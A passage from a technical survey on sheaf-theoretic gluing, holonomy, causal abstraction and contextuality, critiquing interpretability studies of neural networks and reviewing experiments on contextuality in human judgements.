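Some information survives a non-trivial holonomy. Salahshour shows that a group can share exactly the content that every loop leaves unchanged. For example, a half-turn reverses an arrow but preserves the line it lies on. In the triangle of regions, we can still tell whether two decisions in the same region get the same verdict, even though we cannot give "respectful" one meaning across all three.

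With three or more categories, G is no longer commutative, so the order of the relabellings matters. If we relabel the context where a loop starts by h, its holonomy H becomes hHh⁻¹. Relabelling can therefore change which two categories a loop swaps, but the loop will still swap two. The first cohomology is now a set with one distinguished element, which still represents the consistent labellings. It is no longer a group, because the product of two cocycles may not be a cocycle. For three categories on a triangle, the set has three elements, which correspond to no change, a swap of two categories, and a rotation of all three.

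We also have to consider the loops together. Suppose that two loops start from the same context and each swaps two of the categories P, Q and R. If both swap P and Q, we can still distinguish R from the other two everywhere. If one swaps P and Q and the other swaps Q and R, we can't consistently distinguish any category from the others. In the first case, the local translations agree on the contrast between R and the other two on every overlap, so the Laplacian for contrasts between categories has a zero eigenvalue even though no complete labelling is consistent.

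### Twists that come from the method

A global concept map can exist even when the holonomy is −1. Suppose the AI represents decisions as points in a plane, using the same two coordinates everywhere. The main direction of variation is at 0° in hospitals, 60° in care homes and 120° in family homes. When we match two directions, we flip the sign of one if they are more than a right angle apart. The directions at 0° and 60° match without a flip, as do those at 60° and 120°, but those at 120° and 0° need one, so the product of the three signs is −1.

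We cannot choose consistent signs for these three directions, but both coordinates are available in every state, so a global map can use them. The obstruction comes from the one-dimensional summaries rather than from the AI's states.

Noise can also make a consistent loop look twisted. If each sign translation independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a consistent triangle will appear twisted 24% of the time, and a consistent loop of ten contexts will appear twisted 45% of the time.

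### Looking for holonomy in neural networks

Salahshour's paper assumes the translations rather than measuring them, and it leaves open whether living groups have non-trivial holonomy. Researchers have looked for similar structure in neural networks, but some of their methods cannot detect a global obstruction.

In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) studied five language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion. They took 200 pairs of paraphrased sentences, projected each model's activity for every sentence onto 128 dimensions, and built a sheaf Laplacian from the differences within pairs. Activity varies most with wording along the 20 directions with the largest eigenvalues, which Grant and Wang call H¹, after the first cohomology group. Removing these directions changed the models' output 3.5 to 26.5 times as much as removing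 other directions with the same total variance. The 20 directions with the smallest eigenvalues were enough to pick the right fact out of 200 in 60% to 68% of cases. Random sets of 20 directions did worse on four of the models but slightly better on Mistral 7B.

These results show that wording strongly affects the models' activity, which is context-dependence, not a failure to glue. Each sentence belongs to only one pair, so there are no loops and, as Grant and Wang note, the true first cohomology is zero. In an appendix, they used activity from GPT-2 to link 20 sentences into networks that can contain loops. They found non-zero first cohomology in 8 of 25 settings, but random points produced it at comparable rates.

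Every non-zero dimension in that test was 8 or 16. We would expect this if all the sentences use the same eight-dimensional projection, because every translation is then trivial and the calculation counts each hole in the network eight times. On the project page for their workshop paper, Grant and Wang also report that deeper layers of larger models have more persistent holes than random data. A hole makes a non-trivial holonomy possible, but the translations around it may still be consistent.

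Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, multiplied translations around loops in image classifiers. They moved an image around a small circle of 12 points and, at each step, found the rotation that best aligned the network's activity near one point with its activity near the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the product of these rotations differed from the identity by about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the first hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, and by 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ in two layers of a larger network trained on photographs. Their control tests should give zero, but an appendix reports 2 × 10⁻⁷ for loops that barely move and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a network without nonlinear steps.

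Rounding error could explain all of these numbers. The published algorithm uses the same neighbouring points on both sides of each alignment, and the rotation that best aligns a set of points with itself is the identity, meaning no rotation. In exact arithmetic, every loop in every network would therefore give the identity. When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis used separate sets of neighbours, the result rose to 0.222, but the alignment then matches unrelated points, and they treat the increase as an artefact.

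Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also report that holonomy correlates with resistance to adversarial images, at about 0.8 across 20 training runs. The correlation falls below 0.3 after controlling for ordinary accuracy, and rounding error may also vary with how a network was trained. Such small loops can only measure how a representation bends locally, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis state that their measure is not evidence of a topological twist.

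*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) comes closer to testing whether local descriptions combine. Javidnia collected about 200,000 activation vectors from one layer of Llama 3.2 3B as it processed prose, web text and code, sorted them into 128 clusters, and used principal component analysis to give each cluster its own chart of 32 axes. For vectors near the border between two clusters, Javidnia fitted a rotation from one chart to the other and compared it with a rotation calculated from the charts' axes alone. Multiplying these comparisons around 84 loops gave an average holonomy of 0.554, on a scale where 0 is the identity and random rotations score about 1. The average was 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B.

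Replacing the charts' axes with random ones raised Llama's average to 1.002, so the charts are clearly more consistent than chance. But this control does not measure what a consistent set of charts would score with the same amount of noise. When Javidnia removed the least reliable translations, the average fell to 0.456 and only 17 loops remained.

A rough calculation suggests that accumulated mismatches could explain the whole effect. The fitted and calculated rotations differ on a typical border, perhaps because of noise or because they are estimated in different ways. If those differences point in unrelated directions, a loop of only four borders would score about 0.55.

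The way Javidnia multiplies the comparisons is also a problem, because the product depends on how we chose each chart's axes. Each comparison uses the fitted rotation to go from one chart to its neighbour and the calculated rotation to come back, so it is a rotation within the starting chart. Multiplying the comparisons around a loop therefore combines matrices that refer to different sets of axes. Principal component analysis leaves the sign of every axis arbitrary, yet reversing one can change the measured holonomy.

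Javidnia confirms numerically that the mismatch left after relabelling equals the loop's holonomy, but this equality is an algebraic identity that holds for any rotations. Javidnia also acknowledges that the results depend on the calculated rotations and do not prove a topological twist.

None of these experiments used maps for human concepts. A better test would start with directions for one concept, such as "respectful", in several contexts that form a loop. Researchers could estimate each translation twice, from separate halves of the states on the overlap, to estimate its random error. Salahshour proved that, for translations that preserve lengths, the error in a loop's holonomy is at most the sum of the errors on its overlaps, so a holonomy further from the identity than that sum cannot be explained by those errors alone.

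They could then run the same procedure on simulated data with one global labelling and similar noise, to check that the method does not create a twist. If the twist remained, they would still need to look for a global map that uses the AI's full states, because the three directions in a plane would pass both checks.

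## Local explanations and causal abstractions that fail to combine

A concept map can give the right value in every state of an AI's world model and still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. Plain functions that agree on every overlap always combine into one global function, but local maps that also respect cause and effect may not combine into a global map that respects it. Researchers have studied this problem in small machines, hand-built data and networks of causal models, but none of the work described here maps human values.

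### Maps that respect interventions

A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model to a coarser one that preserves the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues developed the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithms that neural networks carry out. Its central requirement is interventional consistency. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, explain it as two routes to the same result. We can intervene on the detailed model and then translate the outcome, or we can translate first and make the equivalent intervention on the coarse model. If τ is the translation, i an intervention on the detailed model and i′ its coarse equivalent, then

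τ(outcome of i in the detailed model) = outcome of i′ in the coarse model.

Causal abstraction is a stronger requirement than fitting the data. Suppose an AI's model of a hospital has one variable for the patient's signature and another for the doctor's, and schedules an operation exactly when the patient has signed. In ordinary records, both people sign or neither does. A coarse model that keeps only the number of signatures predicts these records perfectly, since two signatures mean an operation and none means no operation. If we intervene so that only one person signs, the count is 1 whoever signs, but the operation is scheduled only if the signer is the patient. No rule based on the count can predict both outcomes, so the coarse model is not a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

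An abstraction may also hold for only some inputs. D'Acunto and colleagues cite evidence from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) that combinations of related causal models may explain the internal states of language models better than a single one. In such a combination, one causal model can fit the network on some inputs while another fits it on the rest.

If each input belongs to exactly one of the causal models, the explanations can still be combined, because a list of cases covers every input. Combining them is harder when the network's dynamics carry it from a state that only one explanation covers into a state that they share.

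### Two explanations of a four-state machine

Wang (2026), in *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems*, gives a small example of this. The contexts are regions of a machine's states. At each step the machine receives an input, produces an output and moves to a new state:

| State | After input a | After input b |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | output 0, stay in s₀ | output 0, go to s₂ |
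| s₁ | output 1, stay in s₁ | output 1, stay in s₁ |
| s₂ | output 1, go to s₁ | output 1, go to s₁ |
| s₃ | output 1, stay in s₃ | output 1, go to s₂ |

Wang defines a judge as a pair of maps that translate the machine's inputs and outputs into terms a person can interpret. In this example, the judge leaves the outputs unchanged but merges the inputs a and b, so a person sees only that some input arrived.

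An explanation of a region consists of a simpler machine that uses the interpretable inputs and outputs, and a translation from the region's states to the simpler machine's states. At every step, the simpler machine must produce the right output and move to the translation of the real machine's next state. Two explanations agree on the overlap between their regions if they make the same predictions from every state in it.

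The region {s₀, s₁, s₂} has an explanation with two states. State p₀ translates s₀ and always outputs 0, while p₁ translates s₁ and s₂ and always outputs 1. The region {s₁, s₂, s₃} needs only one state, q, which always outputs 1. The two explanations are compatible because both predict an endless run of 1s from s₁ and s₂, where the regions overlap.

Suppose that one simple machine explained all four states. From s₀, input a leads to s₀ and input b leads to s₂. The simple machine cannot distinguish these inputs, so both must lead it to the same state p, the translation of s₂. From s₃, input a leads to s₃ and input b leads to s₂, so the next state must again be p. But p would have to output 0 forever to match the local prediction for s₀ and 1 forever to match the one for s₃, so no global explanation exists.

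*Presheaves of Explanations on Categories of Systems* (Wang, 2026) allows a translation to treat a state differently before and after a step, and the contradiction depends on this. In the region {s₀, s₁, s₂}, the explanation translates s₂ as p₁ if the machine starts there, but as p₀ if it has just arrived from s₀. In the other region, both translations of s₂ are q. The local explanations therefore disagree about s₂ as an arrival state, but the comparison on the overlap misses this because it covers only predictions from starting states. Similarly, the hospital's panels had matching frequencies, but the hidden marks would have revealed opposite verdicts.

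This detail also means that one of the local explanations is right about each single step but can be wrong about a longer run. If the machine starts in s₀ and receives b twice, it outputs 0 and then 1, but the local explanation predicts 0 both times. If we required each state to have the same translation before and after a step, the region {s₀, s₁, s₂} would have no local explanation to glue to the others, because s₀ and s₂ would need the same translation despite having different outputs.

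Wang warns that small changes to the definitions give different results. Much depends on when we count two explanations as the same:

| Two explanations count as the same if they | Is a global explanation unique? | Do compatible explanations always glue? |
|---|---|---|
| are identical in every detail | yes | yes |
| share a common core | no | yes |
| make the same predictions | yes | no |

Two explanations have a common core if both contain a smaller machine that is a sufficient explanation by itself. A machine that cycles through three states and one that cycles through six, always with the same output, make the same predictions but have no common core. Wang considers predictions the natural basis for comparing explanations in interpretability, since people usually care more about what a system will do than about the explanation's internal structure.

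Uniqueness means that if two global explanations make different predictions, they differ from a starting state in at least one region, so testing region by region will find the difference. This guarantee can fail if each region allows only some of the inputs and we test only those. Wang describes two explanations that agree on every sequence of only a's and every sequence of only b's, but disagree when b follows a.

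The failure in the four-state machine resembles contextuality but is not an instance of it. Wang calls the relationship a structural analogy because the local data are explanations of a machine, not distributions over the outcomes of joint measurements. Wang makes a similar comparison with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. A label that names one concept may work for such a neuron on one kind of data but fail across all the data. This happens because of how the network packs features together, not because of its dynamics.

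The cohomology of the example is still an open question. For one natural version, Wang expects the first cohomology group to be zero. If it is, a test based on that group would miss the obstruction.

### When the same description covers separate cases

Wang gives an exact condition for explanations without memory. Such an explanation has a single state, so it is a rule that maps each interpretable input to an output. One example is a probe that predicts an honesty score from interpretable inputs alone. A fibre is the set of all raw inputs that the judge translates into the same interpretable input. A rule fits a region only if the output being explained is constant on the part of each fibre inside that region.

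Suppose the raw inputs are the points of a thick horseshoe with its open end to the east. The judge reports only how far east a point is, so each fibre is the part of a north–south line that lies in the horseshoe. Fibres through the bend are in one piece, while those further east cross both arms and are in two. The output is 0.5 everywhere in the bend, rises steadily to 0.9 at the tip of the northern arm, and falls steadily to 0.1 at the tip of the southern arm.

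On the northern arm and the bend, one rule correctly predicts the output from distance east alone. Another rule does the same on the southern arm and the bend. The two rules agree on the bend, where both give 0.5. But no such rule fits the whole horseshoe, because points in different arms can be equally far east and have different outputs.

The output is a well-defined function on the whole horseshoe, as the gluing of plain functions guarantees. There is no global rule because a rule may use only what the judge reports. If the judge also reported which arm a point was in, a global rule would exist.

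Wang proves a general version of this for continuous outputs with a connected range and inputs that form a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges). Explanations without memory always glue if and only if no fibre is robustly disconnected. A fibre is robustly disconnected if two separate open areas together contain it and all nearby fibres, and it has points in both.

Under the theorem's assumptions, which include compactness, the condition requires every fibre to be in one piece. The word "robustly" makes an exception for a gap that neighbouring fibres do not share, but a compact set has no such gaps. Points of nearby fibres that lay in the gap would have to accumulate at a point of the fibre inside the gap, where the fibre has none. A non-compact set can have one. If we filled in the space between the arms and then removed a single point, one north–south line would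 be in two pieces. Every line beside it would still be whole, with a constant output, so continuity would force the two pieces to have the same output too.

For human concepts, a disconnected fibre would be a group of cases that share a description but have no intermediate cases linking them. An example is patients and car buyers who signed an agreement yesterday and changed their minds today. As with the horseshoe, adding the setting to the description would let one rule cover both.

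### Approximate explanations

Few explanations are exact, so Wang also considers rules whose output only has to be within a tolerance ε of the correct one for every input. Suppose three raw inputs, each in its own region, have the same interpretable description, and their correct outputs are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Since the rule uses only the description, it must give the same output for all three.

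The midpoint of any two corners is 1 away from both. The centre of the triangle minimizes the largest distance to the three corners, and it is 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each. With a tolerance of 1.1, every pair of regions therefore has a joint explanation, but the three together have none.

The general result follows from a theorem about convex sets that Eduard Helly published in 1923. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point. For a given interpretable input, the outputs that are close enough to every correct output in a region form a convex set. So for outputs in d dimensions, it is enough to check every group of d + 1 regions, but checking smaller groups is not enough in general.

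With a single score, d is 1 and checking pairs of regions is enough. Probabilities for k categories must add up to 1, so they vary in k − 1 dimensions, and we need to check k regions at a time. For four categories and ten regions, that means checking 210 groups of four. If a classifier returns only a category name, checking pairs is again enough.

The gap between the pairwise check and the full one is limited. If every pair of regions has a joint explanation within ε, then any two correct outputs for the same interpretable input are at most 2ε apart. A theorem by Heinrich Jung then guarantees a single output within ε√(2d/(d + 1)) of them all, which is always less than 1.42ε. The triangle is the worst case in two dimensions. A designer who can accept a tolerance about 42% larger needs only the pairwise checks. All these results concern the largest error on any input, whereas people usually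 report a probe's average accuracy.

The triangle's three pairwise explanations use three different midpoints, so they disagree wherever two of them cover the same input. Wang points out that approximate explanations of this kind do glue when they agree exactly on overlaps. The triangle is therefore a case of disagreement small enough to pass a pairwise check, not a failure to glue.

### Causal data without a common model

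Causal data can also be contextual in the strict sense. Sargsyan proved this in Agda, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, while checking parts of Mahadevan's topos causal models, which use category theory to describe causal mechanisms and interventions. Mahadevan's programme motivates sheaves with the idea that local mechanisms can be combined into a unique global one, and Sargsyan's proof shows that this can fail. Here the contexts are pairs of variables that someone can observe together, and the data are the tables of Specker's triangle, which agree on every overlap but have no global section.

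Sargsyan's loop test uses the same kind of sum that exposed the contradiction in the hospital's equations. It labels each pair of variables along the loop 1 if their values always differ and 0 if they always match, then adds the labels modulo 2, which gives 1 for the triangle. Sargsyan proved that, for any set of variables and any commutative group of values, a non-zero total rules out a global assignment of values to the variables. The converse has also been proved for the triangle, so if the labels add up to zero, some assignment produces them.

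The test applies only when the two variables in every pair have a fixed difference, so it cannot be used on Hardy's table. It covers only the simplest part of the cohomology that Abramsky and colleagues defined, in which every edge has the same group of labels.

It is also causal only in a limited sense, because the example contains no interventions. Another of Sargsyan's machine-checked results shows why interventions matter. Suppose a fair coin U determines both X and Y, so that all three are always equal. If we observe that X is 1, Y is certainly 1, but if we set X to 1 ourselves, Y is 1 only half the time, because our action does not affect the coin. A model in which X directly causes Y would give the same observations, but in that model Y would always be 1 after we set X to 1.

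A global section for observed frequencies therefore does not determine which causal model is correct. To test whether local causal models combine, we would have to include their predictions under interventions in the local data. Sargsyan built the triangle by hand and presents it as evidence that the failure can occur, not that it is common. Anyone who assembles a causal model from separately learned parts should check the whole model, not only pairs of parts.

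### Networks of causal models

Several agents may each have a causal model of the same situation but no access to a single detailed model that explains all of theirs. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) argues that asking for a single true model is a mistake. It places each agent, or "subject", at a node of a network. Each node holds the subject's causal knowledge, meaning the probability distributions that its model gives with and without interventions. An edge joins two subjects whose models have a common abstraction, and restriction maps translate each subject's knowledge into that abstraction. These maps must be interventionally consistent. A global section chooses one distribution for each subject so that neighbours' choices have the same translation on the edge between them.

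In one of D'Acunto and Battiloro's examples, subjects A, B and C form a chain. A and B share a single variable X, which summarises two of A's three variables and three of B's five. B and C share a variable Y, which summarises three of B's variables and two of C's. Only one of B's variables contributes to both X and Y. A's knowledge can reach C only through X, B and Y, and it may lose detail at each step. D'Acunto and Battiloro call the knowledge that reaches C relative causal knowledge, and it depends on the path. Two paths between the same subjects can deliver different versions of it, much as translations around a loop may fail to cancel.

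D'Acunto and colleagues developed a more specific version, the causal abstraction network. Its nodes are causal models of one phenomenon at different levels of detail, each with a distribution over its variables. An edge joins a finer model to a coarser one if the coarser one is an abstraction of it. The abstraction sorts the fine variables into groups and replaces each group with a weighted sum of its variables. A matrix V embeds the coarse variables in the fine model, and its transpose Vᵀ performs the abstraction. In a consistent network VᵀV is the identity, so embedding a coarse state and then abstracting it returns the original state.

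Each edge holds distributions over the finer model's variables. The restriction map from the finer model leaves its distribution unchanged, apart from possibly reordering the variables, while the map from the coarser model applies V. A global section therefore requires, on every edge, that

fine variables = V × coarse variables

as an equality between distributions.

This condition is so demanding that even an exact abstraction can fail it. Suppose the fine variables x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal, and the coarse variable is y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is also standard normal. The abstraction is exact. But embedding y gives the pair (y/√2, y/√2), whose members are always equal, while x₁ and x₂ are independent, so the fine and coarse distributions do not form a global section. They fail to do so because the coarse model leaves out detail. The failure is not contextual, since the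 fine distribution is itself a joint model from which we can compute the coarse one. D'Acunto and colleagues also note that exact abstractions on every edge do not guarantee a global section.

They prove that a connected, consistent network has a non-trivial global section exactly when its connection Laplacian has a zero eigenvalue. This matrix is a sheaf Laplacian whose translations are the embeddings. The multiplicity of the zero eigenvalue is the number of independent directions in which all the models can agree, and it is at most the number of variables in the coarsest model. It reaches this maximum exactly when a chain of embeddings leads from the coarsest model to every other model.

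One simulation by D'Acunto and colleagues has a model with three variables and two abstractions of it with two variables each. The embeddings place the two coarse models on planes in three-dimensional space that meet in a line. D'Acunto and colleagues computed both coarse distributions from the detailed one, then repeatedly averaged each model's distribution with those of its neighbours. After 100 steps the network had reached a global section in which every model varied only along a single line. The averaging produced agreement by discarding most of the variation, even though the original detailed distribution already accounted for both coarse ones.

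In this framework, a global section can therefore be missing simply because some models have more detail than others. This resembles contextuality mathematically, but it is not evidence that no joint model exists.

### Learning the networks from data

D'Acunto and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that learns the abstractions from the models' distributions. In synthetic tests with 12 fine variables and 2, 4 or 6 coarse ones, they specified which fine variables belonged together. The algorithm matched the distributions well in every case, but recovering the correct weights was harder with only two coarse variables, because many weights then fit equally well.

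In a harder test, D'Acunto and colleagues did not give the algorithm the groups, so it tried every possible way of grouping the fine model's six variables into the coarse model's two. Only the correct grouping brought the mismatch below 0.0001. When the coarse model instead mixed all six variables, which the permitted kind of abstraction does not allow, the mismatch never fell below 0.1. The algorithm could therefore distinguish a real abstraction from a false one in this dataset, even though the false one passed a simpler test comparing the two models' patterns of variation.

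They then arranged ten models in a chain, a star and a tree, and generated 30 global sections for each arrangement. The algorithm never reported an abstraction that did not exist. It missed some that did exist, but fewer when they allowed up to 50 attempts per edge instead of 10. The star needed the fewest attempts and the chain the most.

The last test used share prices. Five simulated trading agents invested in American industries, grouped into either five broad portfolios or ten narrower ones. One agent used only the broad portfolios. D'Acunto and colleagues fitted its causal model to daily returns from 2022 (representing a falling market), 2023 (a mixed one) and 2020 (a rising one). They then embedded this agent's distribution in finer models to produce the other four agents' distributions.

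Given the grouping of the industries, the algorithm recovered every link in the network, but its weights were slightly off, which changed some of the investments. One agent should have spread 35% of its money equally over three portfolios and 65% equally over three others. With the learned weights, it put nearly the same shares into only one portfolio from each set of three.

D'Acunto and colleagues generated the agents' knowledge from a single source, so a global section existed from the start. The test measures how well the algorithm finds a network whose models fit together, but not how often independently built models would fail to fit together. The method also handles only linear abstractions, and D'Acunto and colleagues say it is not designed for models with many variables or for large networks.

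### Conflicting causal routes

In *Cohomological Obstructions to Global Counterfactuals*, Wu, Xie and Li (2026) look for obstructions in generative models used to answer counterfactual questions, such as how a patient would have fared on a different drug. They argue that models which learn each causal link separately rely on an unchecked assumption that the links fit together. In their example, A affects C both directly and through B. The route through B pushes C towards +4, while the direct link pushes it towards −4.

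Wu and colleagues define an obstruction as a case where no choice of distributions for the variables satisfies all the links at once. They report that a method without randomness, used to resolve the conflict in their example, sends the simulated values towards infinity. Adding noise lets the values settle at a compromise.

The two links give different results for C, so this is a disagreement and not contextuality. An ordinary causal model avoids the conflict by giving C a single mechanism that takes both A and B as inputs. Wu and colleagues also treat a non-zero first cohomology group as proof of a conflict, but a triangle of links can have a non-zero group without any conflict. If every link copies its input, giving A, B and C the same distribution satisfies all three links, but the group is still non-zero because the triangle contains a loop.

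## Measuring contextuality in human judgements and language models

The contexts here are sets of concepts or questions that people assess together. Once every combination of verdicts has occurred, which is likely with real judgements, tests based only on which outcomes are possible cannot detect contextuality. We therefore need a measure that uses frequencies to show how far a set of tables is from having a global section.

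### The contextual fraction

The contextual fraction is the share of the data that no global section can account for. Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, define it by splitting a compatible family of tables, e, into two parts:

e = λn + (1 − λ)r.

Here n has a global section, and r can be any compatible family for the same contexts. The contextual fraction is 1 − λ for the largest possible λ. It is 0 if the data have a global section and 1 if they are strongly contextual.

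We can compute the contextual fraction with a linear program. In the earlier test, we looked for non-negative weights x on the global assignments with Mx = v, where M is the incidence matrix and v lists the observed probabilities. We now require only Mx ≤ v and maximize the sum of the weights. The weighted assignments then account for part of every table without exceeding any entry, and the contextual fraction is 1 minus the sum of the weights.

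Abramsky and colleagues proved that the contextual fraction also equals the largest violation of any Bell inequality, as a share of the largest violation arithmetically possible. For Alice and Bob's experiment, we code the outcomes as +1 and −1 and define the correlation of two measurements as the average of their product. Let S be the sum of three of the four correlations minus the fourth. If there is a global section, S is at most 2. This bound is the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. With or without a global section, S can never exceed 4. Alice and Bob's correlations are 1, ½, ½ and −½, so S is 2.5 and the contextual fraction is (2.5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = ¼. Checking one inequality is enough here because data on a ring of measurements can violate only one at a time, as *Graph Approach to Extended Contextuality* (2019) explains.

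Merging outcomes or dropping measurements never increases the contextual fraction. An analyst who reduces a five-point scale to yes or no may therefore hide contextuality but cannot create it. But adding unrelated concepts can increase the fraction. Two independent sets of concepts with a fraction of 0.7 each have a combined fraction of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

The invented hospital shows how the fraction responds to noise. Suppose that the two verdicts in each panel differ with probability p, instead of always, and that each concept still applies half the time. The average number of unlike pairs, over the three panels, is 3p. A global assignment has at most two unlike pairs and no data can have more than three, so

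3p ≤ 2λ + 3(1 − λ) = 3 − λ.

Therefore λ is at most 3 − 3p, and the contextual fraction is at least 3p − 2. We can reach this lower bound by giving the perfect triangle a weight of 3p − 2 and dividing the rest equally among the six assignments that are neither all yes nor all no. Each pair differs in two-thirds of those assignments, so the total probability that a pair differs is (3p − 2) + ⅔(3 − 3p) = p. The contextual fraction is therefore 3p − 2 when p is above 2/3, and 0 otherwise. It is 0.7 at p = 0.9, 0.4 at p = 0.8 and 0.1 at p = 0.7.

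The fraction is not an error rate. At p = 0.9, a context-free map can make the concepts differ in at most two-thirds of reviews on average, 23 percentage points too few.

Like the earlier test, the program has 2ⁿ unknowns for n yes-or-no concepts, which limits its use. Rings are much easier because a short formula replaces the program.

### Why human answers break the test

All of this assumes the tables agree on their overlaps. Tables of human answers almost never do, because the other questions people see affect how they respond. *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* (Cervantes and Dzhafarov, 2017) gives an example from an experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, in which people chose an animal and a matching sound. They chose "tiger" over "cat" 86% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, but 23% of the time when the sounds were snorting and meowing.

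A global section must give "tiger" a single probability. In the linear program, the total weight cannot exceed 0.23 on "tiger" or 0.14 on "cat", so at least 63% of the data remains unexplained, however people combine the animals with the sounds. Most of this may simply be because meowing makes people think of cats. The CHSH inequality has the same problem, because its derivation assumes that "tiger or cat" is the same variable in both contexts.

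Researchers can't separate two questions in one person's mind the way physicists separate two particles, by placing them so far apart that no signal has time to travel between them. They therefore have to correct for signalling after collecting the data.

### Two ways to correct for signalling

One correction extends the sheaf-theoretic account. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, use a criterion that Vallée and colleagues derived for noisy physics experiments. The signalling fraction is the smallest share of the data that we have to remove to leave a family of tables that agree on their overlaps. Data pass the test if

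contextual fraction > 2 × number of contexts × signalling fraction.

If the data pass this test, any hidden-variable explanation needs more signalling than the data show. With three contexts, the signalling fraction must be below 1/6 to pass, even if the contextual fraction is 1.

The other correction is Contextuality-by-Default, which Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala developed. It treats answers to the same question in different contexts as different variables. Suppose that "loyal" applies in 60% of cases when a panel also judges "protective", and in 40% when it also judges "respectful". This change in frequency is called a "direct influence", and it means the two variables could agree at most 80% of the time. The method finds this maximum for each concept separately, then checks whether all the concepts could reach their maximums at once, given the tables for each panel. If they can't,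 the data are contextual, because context makes the variables differ by more than their frequencies require.

For a ring of n yes-or-no questions, Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, state the criterion as

D = s − (n − 2) − Δ > 0.

Δ measures the direct influences. To calculate it, we code yes as +1 and no as −1 and add up how much each question's average answer changes between its two contexts. The term s combines the correlations within contexts. For three questions with correlations x, y and z, it is the largest of x + y − z, x − y + z, −x + y + z and −x − y − z. In the noisy triangle, each correlation is 1 − 2p and Δ is 0, so D = 6p − 4, which is twice the contextual fraction.

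The two corrections can give different verdicts. Suppose the hospital's panels always find that exactly one concept applies, but favour the first one they consider. The panels consider A then B, B then C, and C then A. The contextual fraction is always 1 in this case, and the other quantities are as follows:

| First concept applies | Signalling fraction | Passes the corrected sheaf test? | Δ | D | Contextual by default? |
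|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | yes | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 55% | 0.1 | yes | 0.6 | 1.4 | yes |
| 60% | 0.2 | no | 1.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 70% | 0.4 | no | 2.4 | −0.4 | no |

In the third row, each concept applies in 60% of cases in one panel and 40% in another. In this example, the sheaf test tolerates a shift between panels of up to about 17 percentage points, and Contextuality-by-Default tolerates up to about 33.

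### Experiments on people

Early experiments found apparent violations of Bell inequalities in human answers. In *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) reanalysed several kinds of data with Contextuality-by-Default and found no contextuality beyond direct influences.

Their largest collection was 73 pairs of survey questions that pollsters had asked in both orders. One Gallup poll asked whether many white people dislike black people and whether many black people dislike white people. The question about white people's attitudes got 42% yes answers when it came first and 54% when it came second. But the share of people giving the same answer to both questions was 82% in one order and 80% in the other. For this pair, D was −0.41.

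Most of the other pairs followed this pattern, which Wang and Busemeyer had already found. With two questions in two orders, D is the change in the correlation minus the direct influences, so it cannot be positive if the correlation stays the same. D was slightly positive for six pairs, but in five of them the change in the correlation was not statistically significant. The sixth had a D of 0.063, and Dzhafarov and colleagues note that one such result among 73 tests is not surprising.

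Dzhafarov and colleagues also examined an experiment with Schröder's staircase, a drawing of stairs that people can see as if from above or from below. Participants judged the drawing at several angles, shown in ascending, descending or random order. For three of the angles, D was −1.23. After similar results for word combinations and other tasks, they proposed that human behaviour might never be contextual.

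Cervantes and Dzhafarov then designed an experiment to have the strongest possible correlations, so that direct influences would be less likely to outweigh them. They recruited 1,799 people online and showed them a summary of four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen*. The summary described the Snow Queen as beautiful and evil, Gerda as beautiful and kind, the Troll as unattractive and evil, and the old Finn woman as unattractive and kind. Each person chose one character from a pair and one matching characteristic from another pair. The following table shows the choices of those who followed the story:

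| Characters | Characteristics | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gerda or the Troll | beautiful or unattractive | Gerda, beautiful: 89%; Troll, unattractive: 11% |
| Gerda or the Troll | kind or evil | Gerda, kind: 84%; Troll, evil: 16% |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | beautiful or unattractive | Snow Queen, beautiful: 84%; Finn woman, unattractive: 16% |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | kind or evil | Snow Queen, evil: 63%; Finn woman, kind: 37% |

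The combinations that fit the story match the possible outcomes of a Popescu-Rohrlich box. Gerda goes with "beautiful", "beautiful" with the Snow Queen, the Snow Queen with "evil", and "evil" with the Troll instead of Gerda. With perfect correlations, s is 4. The direct influences add up to 1.55, so D = 4 − 2 − 1.55 = 0.45. More than 8% of respondents chose a combination that did not fit the story. Including them reduced D to 0.28, with a 99.99% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.506.

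Well over half of the direct influence comes from the choice between "kind" and "evil". People chose "kind" 84% of the time when the characters were Gerda and the Troll, but 37% of the time when they were the Snow Queen and the Finn woman. The screen stated who was kind and who was evil, so respondents decided only which character to describe. The experiment therefore did not test how people apply these value words.

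Basieva and colleagues followed this with six experiments on 6,192 people. In one, a woman called Alice orders two courses and wants one to be high in calories and the other low. Each participant chose for her from two of three menus (starters, main courses and desserts), so the design reproduces Specker's triangle. Three other experiments used the same structure with clothes, presents and exercises. The last two used rings of four choices, one between directions at forks in a path and the other between coloured figures.

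| Experiment | D | Signalling fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Clothes | 1.44 | 0.28 |
| Presents | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| Exercises | 1.22 | 0.39 |
| Directions | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Coloured figures | −0.98 | 0.69 |

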